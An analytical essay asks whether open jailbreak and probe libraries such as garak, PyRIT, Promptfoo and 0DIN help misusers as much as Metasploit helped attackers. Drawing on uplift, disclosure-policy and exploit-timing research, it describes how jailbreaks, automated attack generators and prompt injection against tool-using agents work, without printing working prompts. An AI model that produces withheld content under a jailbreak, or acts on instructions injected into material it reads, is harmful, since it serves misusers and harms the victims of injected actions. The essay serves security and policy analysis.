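# Do open jailbreak libraries help attackers as much as exploit frameworks do?

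## What exploit frameworks and jailbreak libraries contain

Security teams and AI companies publish free collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to answer requests its developer used training or filters to block. People who want to misuse a model can download them too. Do these collections help them as much as Metasploit, a free package of ready-made attacks on software, helps people who want to break into computers?

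Metasploit, the standard example of an exploit framework, packages working attacks on known software flaws so that a user only has to choose a target and an action. Jailbreak tools are about twenty years younger. On the project page of garak, NVIDIA's popular LLM vulnerability scanner, the developers tell readers who know Metasploit that garak does "somewhat similar things" for language models. In the paper that introduced garak, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) accept that its release may at first help malicious users attack deployed models. They expect safer systems in the end, because in ordinary computer security, releasing exploits has prompted research into defences. Whether the same happens with language models depends partly on what each kind of tool gives its user.

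### How Metasploit works

An exploit is code that uses a specific flaw in a program to make a computer do something its owner did not allow. Before 2003, using one took several skills. Somebody had to find the flaw, and somebody had to write code that triggered it reliably, since a clumsy attempt would often crash the program. Many exploits of the period also worked by corrupting the computer's memory, whose layout differed between versions of an operating system, so code that worked on one version could fail on the next until someone with the right knowledge adapted it.

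Researchers published exploits, which spared others the search for the flaw, but the code was hard to reuse. H D Moore spent six months writing and adapting exploits at a small security firm, on a team that attacked clients' networks with their permission. *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010) lists the faults he kept finding. The memory addresses in the code suited only particular systems. The programmers had not recorded how much room the attacker's code could take up or which characters would break it, so even a small change required a test copy of the target system. *Chapter 7. Metasploit*, from an O'Reilly handbook of security tools, adds that each researcher wrote in a favourite language, invented new command conventions and built in one fixed action, which a user could change only by editing the source code.

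Moore's remedy was to separate the exploit from the payload. In Metasploit, the exploit gets into the target machine and the payload runs afterwards, for instance to give the attacker a command line. Each exploit is written as a module, a file in a standard format that lists the settings the attack needs, and the framework combines it with whichever compatible payload the user picks. Encoders rewrite the payload to avoid characters that the flaw would not let through.

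The user has little to enter. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) searched four years of recorded attack traffic for traces of Metasploit. Their paper, *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, describes a command with four main entries: the name of the exploit, the payload, the address of the machine, and a number for the target's system version. The same command can check whether a machine has the flaw before attacking it. They also note that the command-line version suits automated campaigns against large numbers of machines, which the graphical version does not. The user of a finished module doesn't need to know why the flaw exists, where anything sits in memory or how the payload works.

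The modules gained version-specific information only gradually. In the release message for version 1.0, *MetaSploit Exploit Framework v1.0*, Moore (2003) says that one exploit had a single address that worked for two update levels of a Microsoft web server, and that he would like to store addresses for other common combinations. That release, in October 2003, had 11 exploits. The next, in April 2004, had 18 exploits and 27 payloads according to its announcement, *Metasploit Framework 2.0 Released!* (Moore, 2004), or 19 exploits by Moore's later count. Because exploits and payloads were separate, they gave many more usable combinations than 18 finished programs would have.

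Moore recalls that experienced exploit writers called version 2.0 a tool for "script kiddies", people who run attacks they do not understand. He says they took it for a wrapper around other people's code, although the project had rewritten every exploit from scratch. Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework 3.0 RELEASED!* (2007) lists 177 exploits and 104 payloads, and names as users the professionals who test networks, administrators checking that a patch has worked, software vendors and researchers. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in October 2009, kept it free, and announced the thousandth exploit in December 2012 (Rapid7, 2012).

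Before Metasploit, two commercial packages, Core Impact and Canvas, already offered similar abilities to anyone who could afford them, according to a survey of security tools quoted by Ramirez-Silva and Dacier. An attacker with money and expertise therefore gained less from Metasploit than one with neither. The framework was also used to develop new attacks. The book *Sockets, Shellcode, Porting & Coding*, written when the collection held a little over 45 exploits, credits Metasploit with greatly reducing the time and background knowledge needed to write a working exploit.

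### The parts of a probe library

A probe library is a published collection of test attacks on language models, with code that sends them and scores the replies. The garak library divides this work among four main parts.

The generator is the system being tested. It may be a model on a company's servers, a model on the tester's own computer or a whole application with a chat window. A probe is a set of prompts aimed at one kind of failure, and a single run can send thousands of them. A detector checks each reply for that failure, either by looking for particular words or by using a second, smaller model trained to recognise, say, abusive language. The report records every prompt and reply, lists the successful attacks separately, and ranks the probes from most to least successful. Optional components that Derczynski and colleagues call buffs reword the prompts before they reach the model.

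To run garak, the user names a model and, for a commercial one, supplies an access key. If the user specifies nothing more, garak runs every probe it has. By default it collects ten replies to each prompt, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. NVIDIA explains that a result of "840/840" means all 840 replies were acceptable.

Garak most resembles Metasploit in how its collection grows. Derczynski and colleagues complain that many published attacks on language models were research code that needed heavy modification before it would run against anything else, much as Moore had found with exploits in 2003. Their solution, like his, is a standard module. A contributor who learns of a new attack writes one probe, and every user can then run it against any model that garak can reach. Derczynski and colleagues name Metasploit as the precedent.

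Only some of the probes in the collection are jailbreaks. Others test whether a model refers to nonexistent software packages, repeats passages from its training data, or supports false claims. Operators want to know about these faults, but several have no obvious use to someone seeking a forbidden answer.

Three other tools package similar material for different users. Microsoft's PyRIT, released in February 2024, is for professional testers, who write scripts that combine prompts, rewording steps, targets and scoring. A script may send one prompt or coordinate several models in a long conversation. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's testing team, says that PyRIT was built for scale and coverage, and that a more powerful tool like it can do more good or more damage. Promptfoo is for developers testing their own applications. Promptfoo's *Architecture*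 separates plugins, which write hostile inputs for one type of weakness, from strategies, which determine how to deliver them. This division is similar to the one between Metasploit's payloads and exploits. The developer also describes the application's purpose, which the program uses to guide the inputs it writes, according to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*. The 0DIN scanner comes from Mozilla's AI security team and runs on garak. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* lists 179 community probes, which 0DIN traces to garak's own library, plus six from a programme that pays researchers for new attacks. Mozilla added a graphical interface, scheduled scans and comparisons between models, and keeps a larger set of probes for paying customers.

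All of these tools have a sizeable following. On 9 November 2026, Promptfoo had 26,998 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, garak had 9,967 and PyRIT had 4,777, according to Agent Security Index's directory, *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). Rubinlake's *PyRIT* gives about 80,000 downloads of PyRIT in the 30 days to 30 September 2026, but the number of people who downloaded it is probably much smaller, since automated build systems download packages repeatedly. When OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, claimed in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it to date and 130,000 were active each month. These figures include people who use Promptfoo for ordinary quality tests. OpenAI (2026) promised to continue the open-source project.

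The audience for jailbreak libraries now extends well beyond specialists. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial that the software company Red Hat published in September, is written for readers who would have to look up what jailbreaking means. None of the adoption figures separates testers from misusers.

### Fixed prompts, attack generators and prompt injection

A fixed collection of prompts becomes less useful over time. Derczynski and colleagues write that developers correct the failures a known set of prompts exposes, that the set may end up in the training data of later models, and that scores improve while the prompts represent less and less of what a real attacker would try. Companies also update the models they host, sometimes from one day to the next, so a prompt that worked when a contributor added it to a library may fail when somebody downloads it.

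Attack generators are a response to this decay. They are programs, often language models themselves, that write and revise jailbreak attempts automatically. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), by the security consultancy NVISO, describes an arrangement with three models. An adversarial model writes a prompt suited to the application, the target model replies, and a grader model decides whether the attack succeeded. Some generators use the reply to plan the next attempt. According to SecurityWeek, PyRIT accepts a static set of prompts, but it can also produce more prompts from that set and change tactics in response to the replies.

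A generator's quality depends heavily on the model it uses. The original garak's generator used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which the developers trained only to draw out abusive language, using conversations in which people had got an AI system to misbehave. In conversations of five exchanges each, it got replies that a classifier counted as toxic 26.7% of the time from OPT 6.7B, an openly available model from 2022, but 2.9% of the time from GPT-4 and 1.0% from GPT-3.5. Those are weak results against models that are now old, and NVIDIA still labels this component a prototype. They are little evidence of what a generator built on a current model could do.

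Generators are also the part of jailbreak libraries least like early Metasploit. Metasploit made it quicker to write a new exploit, but a person still had to write it. A generator automates at least some of the work of devising a new jailbreak.

Many of the same tools test for both jailbreaks and prompt injection, but these are different attacks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a forbidden answer from the model. In prompt injection, the user is the victim of an attacker who hides instructions in material the AI system reads, such as a web page or email. In Dark Reading's *Generative AI Security Tools Go Open Source*, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says that any data a company feeds to its AI gives an opening to anyone who can influence that data. The consequences are greater when the system is an agent, a model connected to tools such as email, files or a command line,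 because its output can then trigger actions.

Tool labels do not always match this distinction. Derczynski and colleagues list the "do anything now" prompts, a widely copied family of jailbreaks, among garak's options for prompt injection. A count of "prompt injection" tests may therefore include many attacks in which nobody is deceiving the user.

### Uplift and attack success rate

To ask how much a tool helps a misuser is to ask about uplift: the rise in a misuser's chance of causing harm when the tool is available, compared with the best alternative already open to that person. As a formula,

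uplift = P(harm with the tool) − P(harm with the best alternative).

Uplift depends as much on what someone could do without the jailbroken model as on what they can do with it. If someone has a 10% chance of carrying out a fraud with a search engine and an 11% chance with a jailbroken model, the uplift is one percentage point, however easily the jailbreak worked. Uplift also varies from person to person, since experts and beginners have different alternatives.

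The tools report another quantity, the attack success rate, which is the share of forbidden requests that a model answers, as judged by a scoring rule. For example, 0DIN counts 21,428 successes in 390,849 probes, or about 5.5%, against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. The rate helps developers compare two versions of a safeguard under the same test, but it is a poor guide to uplift because it can overstate or understate it.

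The measured success rate can be too high because of what the scoring rule accepts. Some of garak's detectors for "do anything now" prompts check the reply for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken". A reply that contains such a phrase but nothing useful would count as a success. Even a detector that correctly recognises a forbidden answer does not usually show that the answer is accurate, or that the person asking could not have found it elsewhere.

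The average success rate of a collection of prompts can understate how much it helps a misuser, who needs only one prompt that works. If one prompt in a hundred succeeds every time and the other ninety-nine never do, the average is 1%, yet anyone who knows which prompt works gets an answer on every attempt. garak ranks probes by success, which gives that kind of knowledge to whoever runs the scan.

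Derczynski and colleagues themselves call it pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark. A failure in one setting may be harmless in another, they argue, so a security test has to begin from what the operator wants to prevent. A success rate also doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't show who is asking, what that person could already do, or what happens after the reply arrives.

The table compares the two kinds of tool from the point of view of someone who means harm.

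| | Exploit framework (Metasploit) | Jailbreak tools (garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo, 0DIN scanner) |
|---|---|---|
| What the package holds | Working exploits for known flaws, with settings for different system versions; interchangeable payloads; one common interface | Prompts that have caused failures before; code that sends them and scores the replies; in some tools, a model that writes new prompts |
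| What the user still has to do | Find a reachable machine that still has the flaw, identify its system version, and make use of the access | Find a model on which an attack still works, ask for what they actually want, judge whether the answer is right, and carry it out |
| What success delivers | Code of the user's choice running on someone else's computer | Text that the model would otherwise have withheld; in a prompt injection against an agent, an action on the victim's account or files |

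## The argument from cost and skill

To do harm with an exploit framework or a jailbreak library, a person has to get past a safeguard, obtain something usable, and then carry out the harm. Someone attacking a company's network has to make the exploit work, reach files or accounts worth having, and then carry out the harm, which might be theft or extortion. Someone misusing a language model has to get past its refusal, get an answer that is correct and complete enough to act on, and then act on it.

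Exploit frameworks and jailbreak libraries both help mainly with the first step of an attack. People usually argue that jailbreak libraries matter less because this step used to stop nearly everyone who wanted to break into a computer. They add that many people can get a forbidden answer out of a chatbot without any special tool, and then find that the answer does not help them much.

### A worked example

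Suppose that N people want to cause a certain harm. A tool raises their chance of passing one step from p₀ to p₁, and r is the chance that someone who passes that step completes the rest. The number of additional successes is

N × (p₁ − p₀) × r.

The uplift for one person is (p₁ − p₀) × r, and multiplying by N gives the total for everyone who might try. The figures in the table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

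| Invented case | N | p₀ | p₁ | r | Additional successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit framework | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 145 |
| Jailbreak library | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Jailbreak library, where safeguards stop most freely shared prompts | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.02 | about 6 |
| Jailbreak library, where passing the safeguard nearly completes the harm | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 180 |
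| Jailbreak library, with both changes | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 261 |

For 1,000 unskilled attackers, the exploit framework raises the chance of getting into a machine from 1% to 30%, and half of those who get in achieve their goal, so it adds 145 successes. The jailbreak library raises the same group's chance of getting an answer from 50% to 70%, but only 2% of those who get one complete the remaining steps, so it adds 4. Even a perfect library that raised the chance of an answer from zero to 100% would add only 20.

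Stronger safeguards make the library more useful to misusers, as long as it still contains a jailbreak that works. In this example, the exploit framework still adds more successes because the later steps remain as hard as before. The library adds more when safeguards are strong and r is high. The value of r is high for an abusive message, which is almost finished once the model has written it, and low for a poison, because most of the work remains after the model has provided a recipe.

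N may also differ between the two tools. Using a chatbot takes no technical skill, so more people may be tempted to misuse one, but the library in the second row would need a little over 36,000 would-be misusers to match the framework's 145 successes. The formula also leaves out how severe each harm is, and four attacks with a dangerous pathogen would be far worse than 145 defaced websites.

The value of r is the hardest to determine. An average probably overstates the benefit of a tool that mainly helps beginners, since people who needed help with the first step are likely to struggle with the later ones. But r can rise as models improve. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), if a model such as DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical.

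### What attackers already have

The result also depends heavily on p₀, the chance of passing the step without the tool. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) bases its risk assessment method on this kind of comparison. The paper covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run privately and alter, but the method can be applied to other releases. It defines marginal risk as the risk a release adds beyond what existing technologies, closed models or some other reference point already allow.

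To estimate the marginal risk of a release, an analyst identifies the threat and who would likely carry it out, describes the risk and defences that exist without the release as a baseline, and looks for evidence that the release makes things worse. The analyst also considers how easily defenders could respond and states the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. In 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with such a baseline.

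In 2003, an unskilled attacker without Metasploit had to find somebody's exploit code and adapt it, or buy one of the two commercial packages. Metasploit was a large improvement on those options. Someone without a jailbreak library can copy a prompt from a forum, look up the answer with a search engine, or ask an open-weight model that has been modified not to refuse. Because of that last option, jailbreaking a hosted model, one that runs on its provider's servers, helps only to the extent that the hosted model gives better answers than the best unrestricted model the person can use. Some existing defences also work regardless of the tool. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it.

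Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for that job, among which they list Metasploit. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable, because a model adapted for the purpose lets non-experts do much more easily what once required photo-editing software. This second case resembles the rows of the table with a high r, because the image itself does much of the harm. Kapoor and colleagues do not offer their method as a complete guide to release decisions, since it does not weigh the risks against the benefits.

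How much a publication helps attackers also depends on their skill. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that published research most helps people who can apply it but could not have discovered it themselves. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Experts above it would have made the discovery anyway, and people below it cannot use what they read. Easy-to-use exploit code extends the zone down to the script kiddies whom Metasploit's early critics had in mind.

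A jailbreak prompt takes even less skill to use than a Metasploit module. It also takes little skill to find, so while freely shared prompts still work, an attack generator would help only the few people who want a forbidden answer but would not manage to search for a prompt. Once a provider blocks the shared prompts, a generator could considerably help anyone who can run a program but cannot devise a new jailbreak.

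### What defenders gain

The formula includes only what attackers gain from a tool, but publishing an attack can also help defenders. In 2004, the American law professor Peter Swire proposed a model for weighing these effects. *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004), his announcement of the model on a mailing list for security researchers, contrasted the programmers' cliché that there is no security through obscurity with the military one that loose lips sink ships. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the model distinguishes four situations using two variables: how far a disclosure alerts attackers to a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how far it improves the defence.

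| | Disclosure helps attackers little | Disclosure helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps defenders a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Disclosure helps defenders little** | Public domain | Military and intelligence |

A new Metasploit module for an unpatched flaw and a new attack generator both belong under information sharing, because they are valuable to attackers and defenders. For the large AI companies, a jailbreak prompt that has circulated for a year is close to the public domain, since they have probably seen it. The same prompt in a probe library could be very useful to a small firm that has just put a chatbot on its website without ever testing it, and attackers would gain little from its inclusion. This is the open-source situation, which best fits the stated purpose of garak and Promptfoo.

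Swire says advocates of openness assume that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves defences, and spreads those defences to others who need them. He argues that one or more of these assumptions often fails. Disclosure helps defenders most when many third parties use the product, nobody can inform only the friendly ones, and no central authority can put the defences in place. These conditions fit ordinary software well but hosted models less well, because a researcher who finds a new jailbreak can privately tell the few companies concerned. Under Swire's model, the case for publishing a new attack on a hosted model is therefore weaker than the case for publishing a software exploit, unless the companies ignore private reports or the many firms that build on their models need to test for the attack themselves.

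Swire's model also explains why keeping a weakness secret may not work for long. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who escapes or watches will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. Attackers can easily probe software and chatbots over and over, so a provider cannot count on a weakness staying hidden. Swire adds that a defender who fills in old pits and digs new ones between attacks makes each attack resemble the first. The provider of a hosted model can do something similar by changing its safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot change them in copies that people have already downloaded.

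### The defence that an attack was already public

People who publish attacks often argue, in effect, that p₀ is already high. H D Moore did so in December 2005, in a dispute over an unpatched flaw in how Windows handled a type of image file. According to *Windows 0-Day Exploit Helped by Open Source?* (Internet News, 2005), Metasploit added an exploit for it late on a Tuesday, before Microsoft and many security firms had issued warnings, and by Thursday at least 27 malicious websites were trying to infect visitors.

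Moore replied that criminals obviously knew how to use the flaw, since more than 50 variants of the attack existed. He said he had added the exploit so that people could test their own systems without setting off the spyware that the real attacks installed, and so that security companies could develop defences. A user could also pair it with a payload that patched the vulnerable machine. Moore accepted that attackers could use the exploit too, which he said "goes with the territory of releasing public exploits".

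Patrick Hinojosa of Panda Software, a security company, agreed that the attack was circulating before Metasploit included it, and said he could not be certain that Metasploit had helped to spread it. He still thought it unwise to post the module before a fix existed, because it made the attack too easy. Ken Dunham of iDefense, another security company, said that such projects do affect how much attackers exploit a flaw. Moore's evidence showed that some criminals had the attack, but not how many more could use it once Metasploit had done the technical work for them.

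Researchers who publish jailbreaks have reasoned much as Moore did. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues found that attacks a program had generated against some models also worked on others. They justified full publication by arguing that the techniques were simple, similar ones had already appeared, and any dedicated team would eventually have discovered them. Because hand-written jailbreaks were already widespread, they expected the added harm to be small "for the time being", but thought the risks would grow as people adopted models more widely and let them act autonomously. They also informed the companies hosting the models before publication.

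Most misusers, however, are not dedicated teams. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication by its effect on the most capable potential misusers, since many others have less talent and computing power. They would also disregard the argument that a paper adds only a little to earlier papers, or that another group would soon publish the same thing, because every group could say so and the small additions would accumulate. They suggest researchers ask themselves what decision they would want the whole field to make.

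Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) took a different precaution in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, which presents a set of 313 forbidden questions and a program that scores the answers. They chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that researchers could publish models' replies without spreading dangerous information. This safeguard is more specific than the claim that jailbreaks are widespread, because it limits what a reader could learn from the published answers. It does not limit the jailbreaks, which somebody could use with a question whose answer is hard to find. Souly and colleagues took their jailbreaks from social media and earlier research, and found that such methods tend to make a model's answers worse, which would reduce r.

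Calling a jailbreak "already public" also leaves out the work of collecting, sorting and automating. A working prompt may be buried in a forum thread among hundreds that no longer work. Somebody has to find it, try it on current models and write code to repeat the test. A probe library does much of this in advance. Shostack's *Swire on Disclosure*, a comment on a draft of Swire's model, describes a public market in security information, a restricted one for official information-sharing groups, and an underground one. Shostack argues that information moves much more cheaply in the public market than in the restricted one, but it is hard to know how well the underground market works. A criminal may still need a good deal of time or money to get an attack that another already has. Swire replied that there is less reason to withhold information if attackers can make do with part of it and work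 out the rest by repeated attempts.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) take the effort of assembling attacks seriously in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They took all their attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, yet they keep the exact prompts, templates and code private. They judge a release by whether it only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone would need to exploit it. Besides limiting misuse, they withhold this material to prevent developers from training models to pass the benchmark.

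The dispute over software exploits centred on a similar distinction, between describing a flaw and supplying code that uses it. Granick (2005), in *The Price of Restricting Vulnerability Publications*, accepts that working code lets many more people do harm than an ordinary research paper does. A paper explaining how to synthesise the polio virus, for example, does not give readers the equipment to do it. She nevertheless opposes restrictions, because defenders use the same code to test patches and recognise attacks, and because its existence can push a vendor to act. The distinction almost disappears for a jailbreak written in ordinary language, because a paper that quotes the full prompt has already supplied the tool, to which a library adds sorting and automation.

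### Patching a model and patching software

When a provider changes the safeguards on a hosted model, every user gets the change at once, but a flaw in installed software remains on each machine until somebody updates it. Granick describes customers who sometimes failed to hear about a patch, find it or install it properly, and patches that could break other things or create new flaws. Patches also gave attackers the information they needed to write exploits. A Metasploit module could therefore stay useful against unpatched machines long after the vendor had fixed the flaw. By 2020 automatic updates had reduced this problem, and Shevlane and Dafoe list the ease of distributing patches among the reasons disclosing software flaws often helps security.

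A published jailbreak prompt should lose its value more quickly on a hosted model. Zou and colleagues expected the examples in their paper to stop working, since they had warned the providers. But the repair may be less complete than the typical software patch, which Shevlane and Dafoe describe as easy to create, often within weeks, and as removing the flaw fully. A provider that blocks a known jailbreak may have stopped only certain wordings, and people keep finding new ones. Zou and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could adequately fix the underlying weakness. Crude fixes can also block harmless requests, as Maple and colleagues note, because developers may train a system to reject anything that resembles a jailbreak.

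Shevlane and Dafoe worry more broadly that much AI misuse exploits human habits, which are harder to change than code. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, and no software update can remove that habit. They tentatively conclude that publishing research improves security less in AI than in computer security. This argument applies only partly to jailbreaks, because the first weakness is in a system that a company controls. But if someone uses a jailbroken model to deceive another person, the provider's later repair does not help that victim.

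Open-weight models remove the provider's advantage. As Kapoor and colleagues explain, a developer can stop distributing a model but cannot withdraw the copies people already have, and those people can pass it on. By default, the developer also cannot see how they use it. A jailbreak that works on one of these copies keeps working as long as the owner leaves the copy unchanged. The owner can retrain the model to stop refusing, though, so this does not necessarily make a jailbreak library more useful to them. A lasting jailbreak matters more when a company builds a public chatbot on an open-weight model and does not update it. Outsiders cannot retrain that copy, so they still need a jailbreak, and an old prompt from a library may work for years, much as an old exploit does on an unpatched server.

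## What publishing exploit code did to attacks on software

The worked example in the previous section assumed that an exploit framework raises an unskilled attacker's chance of getting into a machine from 1% to 30%. Studies of real attacks do not provide a measured figure to replace this assumption. Researchers can record an attack when it reaches a machine, but they can rarely tell from the recording who launched it, how skilled that person was, or what they would have done without the tool. They can, however, compare how soon attacks on a flaw begin, how numerous they are and how many organisations they reach, with and without public exploit code.

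### Traces of Metasploit on decoy machines

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier made the most direct attempt to isolate Metasploit's contribution to attacks. They wanted to know how much of the attack traffic on the internet came from script kiddies. Traffic does not show an attacker's skill, so they looked for traces of Metasploit, a tool that people without expertise could use.

Their recordings came from the Leurré.com project, which ran honeypots (decoy machines set up only to attract and record attacks) at about 50 sites in 30 countries. Each site simulated three computers and stored every packet sent to or from them. Over nearly four years, the project had sorted the attacking addresses into about 150,000 clusters. Addresses in the same cluster had behaved almost identically towards a site, which suggested that they were running the same program. The sorting was imperfect, since one program can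 leave several kinds of trace and two programs can leave the same one.

To learn what Metasploit's traces looked like, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier attacked one of their own decoy sites in a laboratory. A script ran each exploit in version 2.7 with every available payload against every combination of the site's three simulated computers, which produced about 4,000 recordings. They reduced each recording to a signature of the ports contacted (the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections), the number of computers attacked and the number of packets sent to each. They ignored the timing and order of the attacks, which depend on how an attacker automates them. They also left out exploits that work only if the victim connects first, for example to download a file, because these send nothing to a decoy.

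About 19,000 of the 150,000 clusters matched a signature, but many of the matches were probably coincidences. One exploit's signature matched 3,287 clusters, most likely because many unrelated programs contact the same port in a similar way. To remove coincidental matches, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier used the date Metasploit published each module. They kept a cluster only if the busiest day in its whole history fell within five days of that date. The cluster also had to have either first appeared no earlier than three days before the release, or had an unusually busy day within five days of it, with attacks more than two standard deviations above the average for the surrounding two months. About 700 clusters passed.

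Attacks in these clusters were heaviest from the day before a module's release to two days after it, and peaked the day after release. They came from 72 countries and reached decoys worldwide. Two looser searches also found bursts. In the first, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier compared the remaining clusters with the release dates of later versions of Metasploit, in case the publicity had revived interest in older modules, and found about 1,300 more. In the second, they kept any cluster that first appeared within two days of a release, no matter when it peaked, and found another 80.

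Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected script kiddies' use of a new exploit to build up, peak and then decline over days or weeks, as novices heard about it from each other. The short burst they saw instead led them to infer that a small number of well-organised people were watching for new modules and immediately trying them on machines around the world, probably from networks of hijacked computers. They warned the people who publish Metasploit modules that publishing them helped such groups.

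### How far the burst supports that inference

The method of selecting clusters favoured bursts. If novices had gradually taken up a module over six weeks, the busiest day would have fallen outside the permitted window, and Ramirez-Silva and Dacier would have discarded the cluster.

Some unrelated clusters would also have passed by chance. If their busiest days were spread evenly over four years, an 11-day window would catch about 0.75% of them, or roughly 140 out of 19,000. The main search found 700, well above that number, so coincidence probably does not explain the whole result. The first of the looser searches is less convincing, because it gave each cluster up to seven later release dates to match, and several hundred of its 1,300 clusters could have matched by chance. The search that dropped the rule about the busiest day is a better check on the shape of the curve, but it found only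 80 clusters.

The counts were also small. In the search based on later versions, a single module produced the spike on the day before release. Nearly 230 addresses, mostly in Germany and Spain, attacked two decoy sites, one in Luxembourg and one in France. One person with a network of hijacked computers could have done this, which fits the idea of organised attackers. But if one event can change the curve this much, the curve is weak evidence about Metasploit users as a whole.

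Decoys are also poor at detecting novices. Nobody has a reason to target a decoy specifically, so decoys mainly record attacks that sweep large parts of the internet. A teenager who tried Metasploit on a school's server would not appear in the data. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier accept that their simulated computers, which give attackers only limited responses, showed them "the tip of the iceberg". They could observe the organised users they described, but they had little chance of observing even a large number of amateurs who each attacked one target.

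Some attacks arrived before a module's release, so the published module could not have caused them. Somebody already had the exploit, perhaps from the same public code that Metasploit's developers adapted. A signature made of ports and packet counts cannot distinguish Metasploit from another program that runs the same exploit, so part of the burst may have been a response to news about the flaw. The study is reasonable evidence that some attackers used new exploits widely within a day or so of publication, but much weaker evidence that Metasploit was the reason or that novices were not using it.

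### Exploit code that appears before the patch

*Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) used records from company networks, which give a fuller picture than decoys. Kenna Security commissioned the study and supplied the data, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed it. Kenna sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to repair first, so it benefits if companies believe they need to know what attackers are exploiting. That interest doesn't depend on whether publishing exploit code is harmful.

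The data covered nearly 500 organisations with 13 million machines and other assets. Information on attacks came partly from Fortinet, whose security devices sit on networks around the world. Of the almost 60,000 flaws added to the main public catalogue between 2017 and 2020, 6.5% had public exploit code, 3.7% had been exploited in real attacks, and 1.3% were in both groups. These percentages imply that attackers exploited 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of the rest, and that nearly two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code.

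Cyentia then compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the vendor's patch with flaws whose patch came out first. Exploitation was an average of 98 days earlier when the code came first. The previous volume had put the difference at 47 days. Cyentia explains that the gap widens as the observation period gets longer, so neither number is a fixed delay.

Three hypotheses could explain the comparison or change what it meant for defenders. The first is that early exploit code helps defenders by proving that a flaw is real and prompting quicker repairs. Cyentia found no sign of this. In the first year, organisations took an average of 63 days to repair a flaw when the exploit came first and 53 days when the patch came first. Repairing half of all affected machines took 112 days in the first case and 97 in the second.

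The second hypothesis was that attacks did not start earlier, and that public code only helped security companies detect them sooner. Many security devices need somebody to write a signature for an attack before they can recognise it. If attacks had been going on unnoticed, a new signature should reveal many of them as soon as companies install it. For 17% of flaws, at least one organisation detected an attack on the first day, but first-day detections made up less than 0.2% of all detections. Signatures also tended to arrive sooner when the patch came before the exploit.

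Cyentia did not reject the remaining hypothesis, that early exploit code helps attackers act sooner. It also compared all exploited flaws with and without public code. Those with code were attacked at six times as many organisations, and their total recorded attack activity was nearly 15 times as high. For flaws that let an outsider run code on a machine over a network, total activity was nearly 30 times as high. Cyentia concluded that publishing exploits before patches helps attackers more than defenders, and suggested that publishing them at any time might do so too.

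The evidence about attackers is stronger than the evidence for that conclusion about the balance. Cyentia measured how quickly companies fixed flaws and received signatures, but not the other benefits Granick claimed for public exploits, such as letting a company check whether its patch works.

Cyentia's attack records also differ from the short bursts on the decoys, because they show exploitation spreading gradually over two years. Both patterns could be real if a few attackers try an exploit immediately and many others use it later. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier's selection rule would have excluded many of the later users.

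Slow repairs give those later users time. Organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP's business software.

### Flaws that attract both attackers and exploit writers

The figure of 15 times as much activity does not mean that publishing an exploit multiplies attacks by 15. Criminals, researchers and professional testers are all interested in a flaw that gives an outsider control of a popular web server. If they all wrote their own exploits, public code and heavy attacks would occur together even if no criminal ever downloaded the code.

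Attacks can also lead to the publication of exploit code. A researcher may capture an exploit that criminals are already using and publish it, as happened in effect with the Windows image flaw of 2005, when Metasploit's module arrived after the attacks had begun. This is a particular problem for Cyentia's comparison of code published before and after the patch, since some exploits become public early because criminals were using them. Cyentia claims to have ruled out every other explanation for the shift, but the three it tested included neither of these explanations.

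Differences between vendors show that public exploit code and attacks can be only loosely connected. Attackers exploited a larger share of flaws in Adobe's products than in any other vendor's. Yet Drupal, a program for managing websites, had the largest share of flaws with public exploit code, followed by Apple.

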